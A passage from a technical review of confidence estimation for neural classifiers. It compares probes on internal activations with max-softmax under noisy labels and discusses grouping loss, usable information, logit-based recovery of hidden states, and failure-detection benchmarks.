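With clean labels, the top inputs included the scores for the predicted class and the runner-up at layers 16 and 17, the last two. These scores are closely related to max-softmax and the margin. Although the whitebox meta-model had access to every layer, it mostly relearned the blackbox score, which explains why the trees did no better than max-softmax.

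When only the base model's labels were noisy, the scores for the predicted class at layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 also ranked fairly high, as one would expect if the middle layers were a useful check on a damaged output.

With noise in both sets, the prominent inputs changed again and included the last two layers' scores for the three classes that the base model ranked as least likely. This fits less well with the idea that the useful information is in the middle of the network. Layer 17 is the output, so its probe gives no information that a blackbox meta-model lacks, and layer 16 comes just before it. Part of the gain might therefore have come from fitting a new output layer to the last hidden state. Importance rankings are also unstable when inputs overlap, as the outputs of neighbouring probes do, because the trees can substitute one for another with little loss.

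### Unfamiliar images

In the table, the activations gave an advantage only when the base model had learned from noisy labels. With clean labels, the boosted probes and max-softmax both scored 0.89 on the mixture. About nine in ten of the wrong answers there were for CIFAR-100 images, so the test mainly measured how well each method spotted unfamiliar classes, and the activations didn't help with that. These results support a narrower claim than the one Chen and colleagues make, which is that the whitebox approach is better both in noisy settings and on out-of-domain data, meaning images from unfamiliar classes.

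They also looked at what happens to a user who sets a threshold on familiar data and then meets unfamiliar images. Recall here is the share of right answers that the user accepts, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. With noisy labels throughout, they chose the threshold for each score that gave a recall of 70% on CIFAR-10:

| Score | Precision on CIFAR-10 | Precision with CIFAR-100 mixed in |
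|---|---|---|
| Probes, boosted trees | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Max-softmax | 0.87 | 0.54 |

They interpret the smaller drop, 0.24 against 0.33, as robustness. The image counts give a somewhat different picture. The base model got about 7,740 test images right, so a recall of 70% means accepting about 5,420 right answers. For the probes, a precision of 0.95 then implies about 285 accepted mistakes on CIFAR-10, and a precision of 0.71 implies about another 1,930 accepted answers to CIFAR-100 images. For max-softmax, the corresponding counts are about 810 and 3,810.

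A user who filters with the probes therefore accepts 13% of the base model's ordinary mistakes and 19% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 36% and 38% for max-softmax. The probes are the better filter in both cases, but they are noticeably worse at rejecting unfamiliar images than at rejecting ordinary mistakes, whereas max-softmax is about equally poor at both. So the probes' smaller fall in precision mostly reflects a better filter to begin with, rather than one that copes better with the change in data.

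Noisy labels also hurt other methods that use internal features. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 detectors of unfamiliar images on 396 classifiers. One detector, GRAM, compares correlations between activations throughout the network with the range seen in training. Its AUROC was about 0.94 for classifiers trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels and 0.89 for those trained on the worst human labels. The AUROC of a detector based on the distance to the nearest training images fell from 0.94 to 0.86. They also found that most detectors confuse the classifier's mistakes with unfamiliar images. This matters to anyone who wants to treat the two differently, though it would not matter in the mixed test, where both count as wrong answers.

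### Why noisy labels might leave useful information inside

Random noise need not ruin max-softmax. The formula above also applies to the base model, so if a class has a true probability of q, the probability that an image carries that label after corruption is 1/30 + (2/3)q. A network that learned exactly these probabilities would still predict the right class and rank its answers in the same order, only with lower confidence. But in the experiment, accuracy fell by 13 points and the AUROC of max-softmax fell by 0.17. Some of this must come from having only 21,000 correct labels instead of 30,000. Much of the rest probably comes from the network memorising individual wrong labels, which also distorts its answers to new images.

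Networks often learn the true pattern before they memorise the exceptions. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) followed simple networks through training. After five passes through the data, the networks predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled examples when 20% of labels were wrong, and for 83% when 80% were wrong. Test accuracy peaked between the third and sixth pass. Memorisation began around the tenth to twelfth pass, and test accuracy declined as the networks memorised more of the wrong labels.

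This order isn't universal. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found that networks learning modular addition fitted wrong labels slightly faster than right ones when each training step used the whole dataset. The same happened with a small classifier of handwritten digits.

The probes depend on the true pattern surviving somewhere in the network after memorisation. Several experiments suggest that it does, mostly in the earlier layers. In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-100 after shuffling half of the labels. By the end of training, the final layers grouped the mislabelled images by their false labels, while the early layers still grouped them by their true classes. Resetting only the last convolutional layer to its state earlier in training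 brought the network back to more than 90% of the accuracy of the best version saved before memorisation took hold.

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) reached a similar result with a different kind of probe. At a given layer, the probe finds the 30 training images whose hidden states are most similar to the input's and predicts their most common label. When 40% of CIFAR-10 labels were randomised, the probe predicted the true class of mislabelled images in the earlier layers and the assigned label in later ones. On data without added label noise, predictions that settled in an early layer were more likely to be right.

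The effect extends to small language models. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer model on four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong answers. They converted each layer's hidden state into a prediction of the answer's first digit. For wrong answers the model had memorised, the prediction at the third layer was the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10%. At the fourth layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

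These findings would explain why the trees used the middle layers when only the base model's labels were noisy. The main evidence against this simple explanation comes from *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), in which Maini, Mozer and colleagues looked for the layers that store wrong labels. They trained networks with 10% of the labels wrong, then reset one layer at a time and retrained it on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network still produced nearly all of the memorised wrong labels, so other layers must also have held that information. They also switched off individual neurons (or channels, in convolutional layers). On average, switching off about five changed the prediction for a mislabelled image, compared with about 16 for a correctly labelled one. Those neurons were scattered across the network.

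The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Maini and colleagues asked which weights the network needs to reproduce a wrong label, while Stephenson and colleagues asked at which depth the true class can still be recovered. An early layer might help store a wrong label and still keep images of the same class close together. Chen and colleagues' design requires only that the true class be easy to read from some layer, whether or not memorisation is confined to the end of the network.

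Depth may not be essential, since Liu and Lu's networks had only one hidden layer. After training on modular addition with 80% of labels wrong, the networks gave poor outputs, but keeping only the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights let them answer new sums almost perfectly. They had learned the rule, but the memorised labels masked it. However, this filter relies on knowing the form of the solution to modular addition, and nobody has such a formula for classifying photographs.

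### A rival explanation: more training data

The probes are themselves classifiers, trained on 10,000 images that the base model was not trained on. When only the base model's training labels were noisy, the labels on these images were all correct. A separate small network trained from scratch on the same images would also disagree with the base model on some of its mistakes, and a meta-model could use that disagreement without any access to the base model's activations. The blackbox meta-model used the same images, but for each one it received only the base model's probabilities and whether the base model was right.

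The 0.08 gap between the boosted probes and the boosted blackbox meta-model therefore reflects both internal access and extra class labels. Chen and colleagues ran no control that would separate these effects, such as a meta-model given the outputs of an independent classifier trained on the same 10,000 images.

The best indirect evidence that extra data isn't the only explanation comes from *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025), which fitted probes to the base model's own corrupted training set. For each layer and class, Ketha and Ramaswamy found the main directions in which the hidden states of that class vary. The probe assigns a new image to the class whose directions lie at the smallest angle to the image's hidden state. It is fitted without any images or correct labels that the network didn't already have.

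On handwritten digits with 72% of the training labels changed, the network got 34% of test images right, while the probe on its later layers got over 80%. On photographs of clothing, the figures were 25% and about 75%. Logistic regression and other standard probes did about as well. The network therefore contained information about the correct labels that its output layer did not use.

The results closest to Chen and colleagues' set-up are for a ResNet on CIFAR-10:

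| Share of training labels changed | Best probe's accuracy relative to the network's |
|---|---|
| 18% | 0.4% lower |
| 36% | 20% higher |
| 54% | 67% higher |
| 72% | 119% higher |

Chen and colleagues changed 30% of the labels, which is between the levels at which Ketha and Ramaswamy found no gain and a moderate gain. Ketha and Ramaswamy chose the best layer by its accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the probes' measured accuracy. They also trained without standard regularisation, and leaving it out makes memorisation worse. Their probes predict the class of an image. A more accurate second prediction should help catch the base model's mistakes, but they did not test it as a confidence score.

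Their experiments also point to a simpler remedy. For the digits, stopping training at the point of best accuracy on held-out images kept the network above 90%, even with 72% of the labels changed. For the clothing, the best probe came close to the early-stopped network but was not clearly better. Chen and colleagues' table has no early-stopped base model, so the probes may owe some of their advantage to comparison with a network that had trained for too long. Early stopping might not fix the confidence scores, though. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues cite work on noisy labels in which it improved accuracy but did not guarantee good calibration.

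## When internal activations can add information, and when they cannot

If a classifier's output probabilities are exactly right, its internal activations cannot improve on max-softmax. Let q_k(x) be the true probability that input x belongs to class k. It can lie between 0 and 1 when the input doesn't settle the matter, as with a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog. Suppose the base model outputs these values, so that p_k(x) = q_k(x) for every class. It predicts the most probable class, so its chance of being right is

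P(right | x) = max_k q_k(x) = max_k p_k(x)

which is the max-softmax score.

A network without random components computes its hidden states h from x alone. All the inputs that produce a given output p have the same chance of being right, max_k p_k, whatever their hidden states. So

P(right | p, h) = max_k p_k

and knowing h changes nothing.

Ranking answers by this chance also gives the best AUROC. Suppose two inputs have answers with chances a and b of being right, where a > b. The pair counts towards AUROC only if one answer is right and the other wrong. The probability that only the first answer is right is a(1 − b), and the probability that only the second is right is b(1 − a). The first probability is larger by a − b, so ranking the first answer higher gives a better AUROC on average. Max-softmax does this for every pair, so no other score computed from x can have a higher AUROC on average.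 *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* proves a stronger result, that no other score's ROC curve rises above this one at any point. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) adds that any score with the best possible AUROC must put inputs with different true probabilities in the same order.

The best possible AUROC may be low. If a model gives half the inputs a top probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, and is correct at exactly those rates, its AUROC is only 0.70. A mediocre AUROC is therefore not evidence that the activations contain information that the output lacks.

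The best predictor of a model's mistakes is also not always the best guide for deciding which inputs to pass to another model. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies systems in which a small model passes doubtful inputs to a larger one. The best rule compares the two models' chances of being right on each input. The small model's chance alone is enough if the larger model is equally reliable on every input. Otherwise, the system may pass on inputs that the larger model gets wrong just as often.

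### Why a trained network falls short of the ideal

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, use a version of this argument to explain why hidden states might help with language models. Their Proposition 4.1 concerns a yes/no label Y and a model f trained with cross-entropy loss. For an input whose true probability of "yes" is q, the expected loss is

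−q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f)

(the loss printed in the paper lacks the minus signs). Setting the derivative to zero gives f = q, so the best function is f*(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). The proposition adds that

Y ⊥ X | f*(X)

which means that once f*(X) is known, the input X gives no further information about Y. If f* is 0.8 for a thousand different inputs, each of them has an 80% chance of being a "yes", and no feature can separate the likelier ones.

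The proposition requires that training be free to choose any measurable function, and that it minimise the average loss over the whole population of inputs instead of a finite sample. Liu and colleagues consider the result a good guide for traditional classifiers, which they contrast with language models. But no real classifier meets either requirement, and the base model that memorised wrong labels in the 2018 experiment was far from meeting them.

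The paper's Corollary 4.2 states that if the loss has a different minimiser from f*, independence fails for some distribution of the data. This is too strong. The expected value of the loss (Y − √f)² is smallest at f = q², not q, but q² still identifies q, so independence holds. Independence fails only if the loss leads the model to give the same output to inputs with different values of q. Absolute error, |Y − f|, does this because its best prediction is 1 whenever q is above one half, so inputs with q = 0.65 and q = 0.95 get the same output.

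The main problem with language models is the training target, not the form of the loss. Next-token training also uses cross-entropy, which is a sound loss for predicting the next token, but the next token in a text is a different target from the correct answer to a question.

The condition under which activations are useless is weaker than having perfect probabilities. It is

P(right | p, h) = P(right | p)

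Suppose answers with a top probability of 0.8 are right 60% of the time, and answers with 0.7 are right 90% of the time. Max-softmax then ranks them the wrong way round, but a blackbox meta-model can learn to swap them. Activations help only if they separate inputs that have the same output. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026), the corresponding gain under log-loss is a conditional mutual information. If R records whether the answer is right, the most that activations can add is

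I(R; h | p) = H(R | p) − H(R | p, h)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about R, in bits. The gain can be positive because the network's errors differ between inputs with the same output, because its training had another target, or because the output is too small to carry what the layers held.

### Same output, different chances of being right

Suppose a base model gives the same output, with a top probability of 0.8, for two groups of 100 inputs each. It is right on 95 inputs in group A and 65 in group B. That is 160 of 200, or 80%, so the top probability is perfectly calibrated overall. But every answer has the same top probability, so AUROC is 0.5.

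Now suppose a feature inside the network identifies the group, and a whitebox score ranks A above B. There are 160 × 40 = 6,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer:

| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 95 × 35 = 3,325 | 3,325 |
| A | A | 95 × 5 = 475 | 237.5 |
| B | B | 65 × 35 = 2,275 | 1,137.5 |
| B | A | 65 × 5 = 325 | 0 |

The credit totals 4,700, so AUROC is 4,700/6,400, or 0.734. A user who accepts only group A gets 95% accuracy instead of 80%, at half the coverage.

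Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, estimate the loss from such hidden differences, called the grouping loss. It is one of three parts of the Brier score, the average squared gap between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). In the example, the Brier score is 0.16, with 0 from calibration error, 0.0225 from differences between the groups, and 0.1375 from randomness within them. In bits, knowing the group removes 0.11 of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is right. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that recalibration cannot reduce the grouping loss, since any function of 0.8 gives all 200 answers the same new score.

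Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for such groups in 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Among images with similar top probabilities, they used a decision tree on the activations of the penultimate layer to find regions where the classifier was right more or less often. On ImageNet-R, which shows some of the same classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami, most networks had substantial grouping loss, even after recalibration. The regions seemed to reflect how realistic an image was and what kind of rendition it showed. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A language model that sorted questions by topic also had grouping loss on topics absent from its training, but they detected none on familiar topics. The method gives only a lower bound on grouping loss, so familiar data may also contain groups that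 the tree missed.

Text-only scores can also hide differences in calibration between groups. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) tested Mistral 7B on the birth dates of about 5,000 people, scoring confidence by how well repeated answers agreed. The scores were close to calibrated overall and for American and French people, but far off for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The average effect was small, though. The estimated grouping loss was 0.0021 for birth dates, about a tenth of the figure in the two-group example, and 0.0095 for composers of songs.

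### Outputs trained for another target

Suppose people often write that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A language model that perfectly reproduced how often they write "Sydney" and "Canberra" would have ideal next-token probabilities, but those probabilities would measure how common each claim is, not whether it is true. If the model also learned which texts are reliable, its hidden states might distinguish true claims from merely common ones, though training does not guarantee this.

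Grammar offers a well-controlled test of the same idea, because a sentence can be grammatical but unlikely, or common but ungrammatical. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made damaged copies of 50,000 English sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token to tell the originals from the copies, then tested it on sentences that linguists and other people had judged. In English, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the length-normalised probability of the sentence did. The English-trained probe also transferred to other languages. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe's AUROC was 0.83 in Swedish and 0.70 in Italian, compared with 0.66 and 0.56 for length-normalised probability.

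The probe did worse than sentence probability on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in how plausible their meaning was. The probe had picked out one property that sentence probability mixes with others, so the hidden states were not simply a better version of the output.

As with the 2018 probes, part of the probe's advantage on grammar may come from training on labelled examples rather than from access to the model's internals. Grammar is also a much simpler property than truth, so success on grammar does not imply success on truth.

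### How much a small output leaves out

An image classifier with ten classes outputs probabilities that add up to 1, so only nine of them are independent. If its last hidden state has 512 activations, that state can change in 503 independent directions without affecting the output. Some of those directions might indicate that the image is blurred or the object is partly hidden.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much survives in outputs of different sizes. They showed vision-language models computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, many of them degraded by noise or blur, and asked for a one-word answer to whether a certain object was present. They then trained linear probes to predict properties of the scene from the hidden states or from the logits for that word. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

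| Input to the probe | Error in noise level | Colour of the object asked about | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden state | 0.01 | 85% | 0.60 |
| About 500–600 logits | 0.02 | 85% | 0.84 |
| About 30–40 logits | 0.08 | 84% | 1.51 |
| Only the top 20 for each question | 0.08 | 48% | 1.55 |
| "Yes" and "no" logits | 0.78 | 14% | 1.78 |
| No information | 1.00 | 12% | 2.00 |

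Image degradation affects the model's answers and can be recovered almost perfectly from the hidden states, but the probabilities of "yes" and "no" contain little information about it. A few hundred logits recover most of what the hidden states hold. The top 20 logits do worse than a fixed set of 30–40, partly because the tokens in the top 20 vary between questions, which leaves gaps in the data. Fedzechkina and colleagues did not try to predict whether the answer was right, so the table shows what information a meta-model could use but not how much its AUROC would improve.

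### From log-probabilities back to the last hidden state

For a language model, the complete output usually contains everything in the last hidden state. The model multiplies this state, a vector h of d numbers, by a matrix W with one row w_i for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. The logits are z = Wh, so the log-probabilities are

log p_i = w_i · h − c

where c = log Σ_j e^(z_j) is the same for every token. The probabilities alone do not reveal this constant. Subtracting the log-probability of a reference token r removes it:

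log p_i − log p_r = (w_i − w_r) · h

Each token i gives one linear equation in the d unknown entries of h. With d independent equations, the solution is unique.

A toy model has two activations, h, and three tokens, whose rows in the unembedding matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If h = (2, 1), the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the log-probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Subtracting the last log-probability from the first two gives 2 and 1, which are the entries of h.

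Enough independent equations exist if the differences w_i − w_r span all d dimensions. Equivalently, no nonzero change to h leaves every logit unchanged or shifts them all by the same amount. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) assumes, for convenience, that all d columns of W are independent. That assumption rules out changes that leave every logit the same, but not a uniform shift, which softmax would hide. If the differences do span all d dimensions and W is known, computing Wh from the recovered h also restores the lost constant.

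*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who doesn't know W can still recover h up to an unknown linear transformation. For a linear probe, this is nearly as good as h itself, because the probe learns its own weights. The recovery requires d + 1 log-probabilities, one of them for the reference token. In practice, Nazir and colleagues got better results with about d + 100 randomly chosen tokens, probably because some tokens' rows of W are almost linearly dependent.

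A list of the top 20 tokens gives much less information than this. It provides 19 differences, so if d is 4,096, at least 4,077 dimensions remain undetermined. The list also limits them slightly, because every other token must be less likely than the twentieth. Some interfaces have let users recover more by raising the logits of chosen tokens, but Finlayson and colleagues estimated that one complete distribution from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would take about 25,000 requests, or 800 after a costly one-off preparation, and both are too many to be practical for scoring every answer.

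A blackbox estimator that sees the full output vector effectively has the last hidden state, and lacks only the earlier layers. It has much less access when it sees only the top 20 tokens or the probability of the chosen one. The full output of a classifier with many classes can also reveal its last hidden layer. ConvNeXt Tiny, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested, computes 1,000 logits from 768 activations, so its full output would normally determine its penultimate layer. A blackbox meta-model that uses the outputs for all the classes might therefore detect some of the groups that it can't distinguish by the top probability alone.

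### Information that a probe can use

The network computes its hidden states from the text or image it receives, so under the standard definition of information, they contain no more information about an answer's correctness than the input and the answer do. But this definition ignores how hard the information is to extract. A linear classifier works better on a late layer than on raw pixels, even though the pixels contain at least as much information.

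Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Their definition therefore fixes a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in V can achieve from X:

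H_V(Y | X) = inf_(f ∈ V) E[−log f[X](Y)]

The usable information is how far X reduces this loss compared with having no input:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted family, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently, and the answer is right exactly when their signs agree. Together they contain one bit of information about correctness. A linear probe can't use any of it, because neither activation predicts correctness alone and no weighted sum of the two detects agreement, but a small network with one hidden layer can use all of it. So a linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent.

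A linear probe can perform worse than max-softmax even when the hidden state it reads fully determines the output. For example, a yes/no classifier might have the logit gap z = w · h and answer "yes" when z is positive. Max-softmax is then 1 / (1 + e^(−|z|)), which is high at z = 4 and z = −4 and low near zero. A linear score in z can't follow this pattern because it can only rise or fall steadily. If mistakes cluster symmetrically around zero and nothing else in h helps predict them, the linear probe's AUROC is 0.5, even though max-softmax may work very well.

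Giving the probe both inputs avoids this problem. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline together with the representation under study, then compare their performance. For confidence estimation the baseline would be the output probabilities, including max-softmax itself, and the quantity to estimate is

I_V(h → R | p) = H_V(R | p) − H_V(R | p, h)

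This counts only what the activations add. Comparing a probe on h alone with a score computed from p can understate that contribution, because the probe may capture information that p lacks but miss information that p already contains.

Hewitt and colleagues found that their conclusions about where a language model stores grammatical information depended on the comparison they used. For identifying parts of speech in the model ELMo, the usual comparison with the input layer gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. When both probes also received the input layer, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap from 0.04 to 0.02. Part of the apparent loss in the later layer was information that the input layer already supplied.

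The same information can be more useful in one form than in another. Nazir and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the next-token distribution at a single step. When they converted the distribution to a linear transformation of the hidden state, the model reconstructed 24% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 17% for an earlier method that used the probabilities directly. For the pretrained Llama 2, both methods reconstructed about 27% exactly.

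Usable information is also defined by the best predictor in the family, which training can find only with enough labelled answers. Xu and colleagues show that the error in estimating usable information from n examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and is larger for more flexible families. A probe on 4,096 activations has 4,096 weights to fit, while a rule based on max-softmax may need only a threshold. With only a few hundred labelled answers, the probe may miss a useful direction in the hidden states or fit one that works only on those answers.

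## Benchmarks of image classifiers: why max-softmax remained the default

From 2018 onwards, several research groups proposed confidence scores that use the internals of an image classifier, and reported that these scores beat max-softmax. In 2022, two benchmarks tested such scores on a much wider range of images, and none consistently beat max-softmax in either benchmark.

### How the rivals use the network's internals

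ConfidNet adds a small network on top of the classifier's penultimate layer. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained this network to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. If the classifier gives "deer" 0.7 and "horse" 0.2, the target is 0.7 when the image shows a deer and 0.2 when it shows a horse. The true class of a new image is unknown, so ConfidNet must estimate this probability from the hidden state.

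Because the target is a graded number, ConfidNet can learn from the classifier's own training images, where mistakes are rare. Training it on held-out images instead made it worse in five of six set-ups, since the held-out sets were small and contained few mistakes. But whenever the classifier is right, the true class is the predicted class, so the target equals max-softmax. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images, and on those ConfidNet was trained to reproduce the score it was meant to replace. Corbière and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of the classifier's earlier layers, so the final score no longer depends only on the base model's own activations.

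Trust Score compares distances. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, defined it as

distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

where the distance to a class is the distance to its nearest training example, after an optional step that discards outliers. If the classifier answers "deer", the nearest deer is at distance 2 and the nearest example of any other class is at distance 3, the score is 1.5. If the distances are the other way round, it is 0.67, which suggests a mistake. The distances can be between raw inputs or between hidden states.

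Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a high enough Trust Score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low enough one means it disagrees. The proof doesn't cover inputs on which even the best classifier is often wrong. In their experiments, Trust Score beat the classifier's own confidence on small tabular datasets, but its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On image datasets it gave little or no improvement, and they call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result".

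Density scores measure how far an input's hidden state is from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice. It uses the mean hidden state μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the hidden states vary in each direction:

D(h) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Dividing by the covariance makes a shift of 5 units count more in directions where the training data vary less. A large D means low confidence. The method came from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, and by 2021 it was among the best methods for that task.

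Corbière and colleagues reported these AUROCs:

| Test data | Max-softmax | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.885 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.842 | 0.863 |
| CamVid (road scenes, by pixel) | 0.844 | 0.683 | 0.850 |

ConfidNet scored highest in all five comparisons, but by 0.006 at most. Trust Score scored below max-softmax in all five, although on CamVid it used only a small sample of the pixels because searching all of them for nearest neighbours would have taken too long.

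### Three faults in earlier tests

By 2022, four research fields were working on confidence scores with little contact between them, studying misclassification, unfamiliar inputs, selective classification and uncertainty. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) identified three faults in how these fields tested their methods.

One problem was that each field used its own measures, which excluded some competing methods or unfairly favoured them. Work on misclassification used AUROC, which can improve when a method makes the classifier less accurate. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and its confidence score has an AUROC of 0.80. A new training method adds ten mistakes, all of which score below every right answer, and changes nothing else. The ten old mistakes still score below a right answer 80% of the time and the ten new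 ones always do, so AUROC rises to about 0.90 while accuracy falls to 80%.

Another reason was that most tests covered few of the problems that arise in practice. They used ordinary test images or images from entirely new classes, but rarely images in between, such as blurred photographs or scans from another hospital.

The third concerned research on unfamiliar inputs. The stated purpose of this research was usually to prevent a classifier's mistakes, but the experiments tested whether a score could identify which dataset an image came from. Suppose a classifier of apes and bears correctly labels an ape of a species it has never seen. A user would want to accept that answer, but this kind of test may count accepting it as an error. The test also counts high confidence in an ordinary picture of a bear as correct, even if the classifier labels the bear an ape.

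Jaeger and colleagues proposed AURC as a common measure because it counts every accepted mistake, whatever its cause, and reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well its confidence scores rank its answers.

### What the wider benchmark found

Their benchmark used six datasets. Besides SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it included animals photographed by automatic cameras (iWildCam), microscope images of tissue (CAMELYON-17) and ImageNet photographs sorted into 13 broad categories (BREEDS). Jaeger and colleagues tested classifiers on ordinary images and on three kinds of shift:

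- corrupted images, with 15 types of damage such as noise and blur at five intensities
- familiar classes in an unfamiliar form, such as new breeds of an animal or tissue from new hospitals
- entirely new classes, for which every answer is wrong

The comparison covered 12 scores on ordinary convolutional networks and nine on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. It did not include Trust Score. Several scores used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly (here 50 times) with a random set of neurons switched off each time, then averages the outputs. Two other methods change how the classifier is trained. DeepGamblers adds an output for declining to answer, and a method by DeVries and Taylor trains a confidence output alongside the class outputs.

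These are some of the AURC values for the convolutional networks, multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better.

| Test images | Max-softmax | Max-softmax with dropout averaging | ConfidNet | DeepGamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 |
| iWildCam, new locations | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 88.8 |
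| CAMELYON-17 | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 |
| CAMELYON-17, new hospitals | 143 | 151 | 132 | 218 |

DeVries and Taylor's method had the best value of all on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 5.22, but the worst on CIFAR-100, 91.3.

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat max-softmax across a realistic range of failures. They counted either of the first two columns as max-softmax, and one of the two was best or close to best everywhere except on new classes, though this was least true of the tissue images. Dropout averaging requires more than blackbox access, because the user has to switch off neurons inside the network and run it 50 times.

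AURC was a reasonable choice for comparing whole systems, but it doesn't isolate what the activations add. Jaeger and colleagues chose separately for each score whether to train the classifier with dropout, so the columns sometimes describe different classifiers. On CIFAR-100, the classifier behind the max-softmax figure was right on 75.1% of images and the one behind ConfidNet on 73.3%. Elsewhere in the paper they give max-softmax results for a classifier that also reached 73.3%, and its AURC was 77.4, worse than ConfidNet's 72.7. Matching the classifiers by accuracy in this way gives the following AUROCs on ordinary test images:

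| Test images | Accuracy | Max-softmax | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.1% | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 0.937 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 0.873 | 0.889 |
| BREEDS | 92.7% | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| CAMELYON-17 | 94.0% | 0.892 | 0.956 |
| iWildCam | 76.0% | 0.875 | 0.708 |

ConfidNet improved confidence estimates on three datasets, and by a lot on the tissue images. The tissue classifier has only two classes, so its output amounts to a single number, which may have left more for the hidden state to contribute. But ConfidNet was far worse on the wildlife photographs. Someone with a new dataset would need labelled images from it to find out whether ConfidNet would help.

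Rounding can make max-softmax look worse than it is. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which can't represent values extremely close to 1. If the top logit leads the others by more than about 17, the probability rounds to exactly 1, and all such answers tie. This happened to 82% of the vision transformer's answers on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC of max-softmax was 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit ones. A competing score could therefore appear 0.09 better than the 32-bit version only because of rounding. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit numbers in their main results and suggest temperature scaling before the softmax as an alternative.

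### Entirely new classes

The exception was images from classes that the network had never seen. For this test, Jaeger and colleagues mixed new-class images with familiar ones and left out the classifier's mistakes on the familiar ones. What remained was a test of telling unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones. The AURC values below, again multiplied by 1,000, are for the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100:

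| Test images | Max-softmax | Largest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| Unseen members of known categories | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| New classes: SVHN | 456 | 452 | 470 |

The differences on new classes are larger than they look. With so many wrong answers in the mix, even a perfect ranking has a high AURC, of about

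(1 − a) + a ln a

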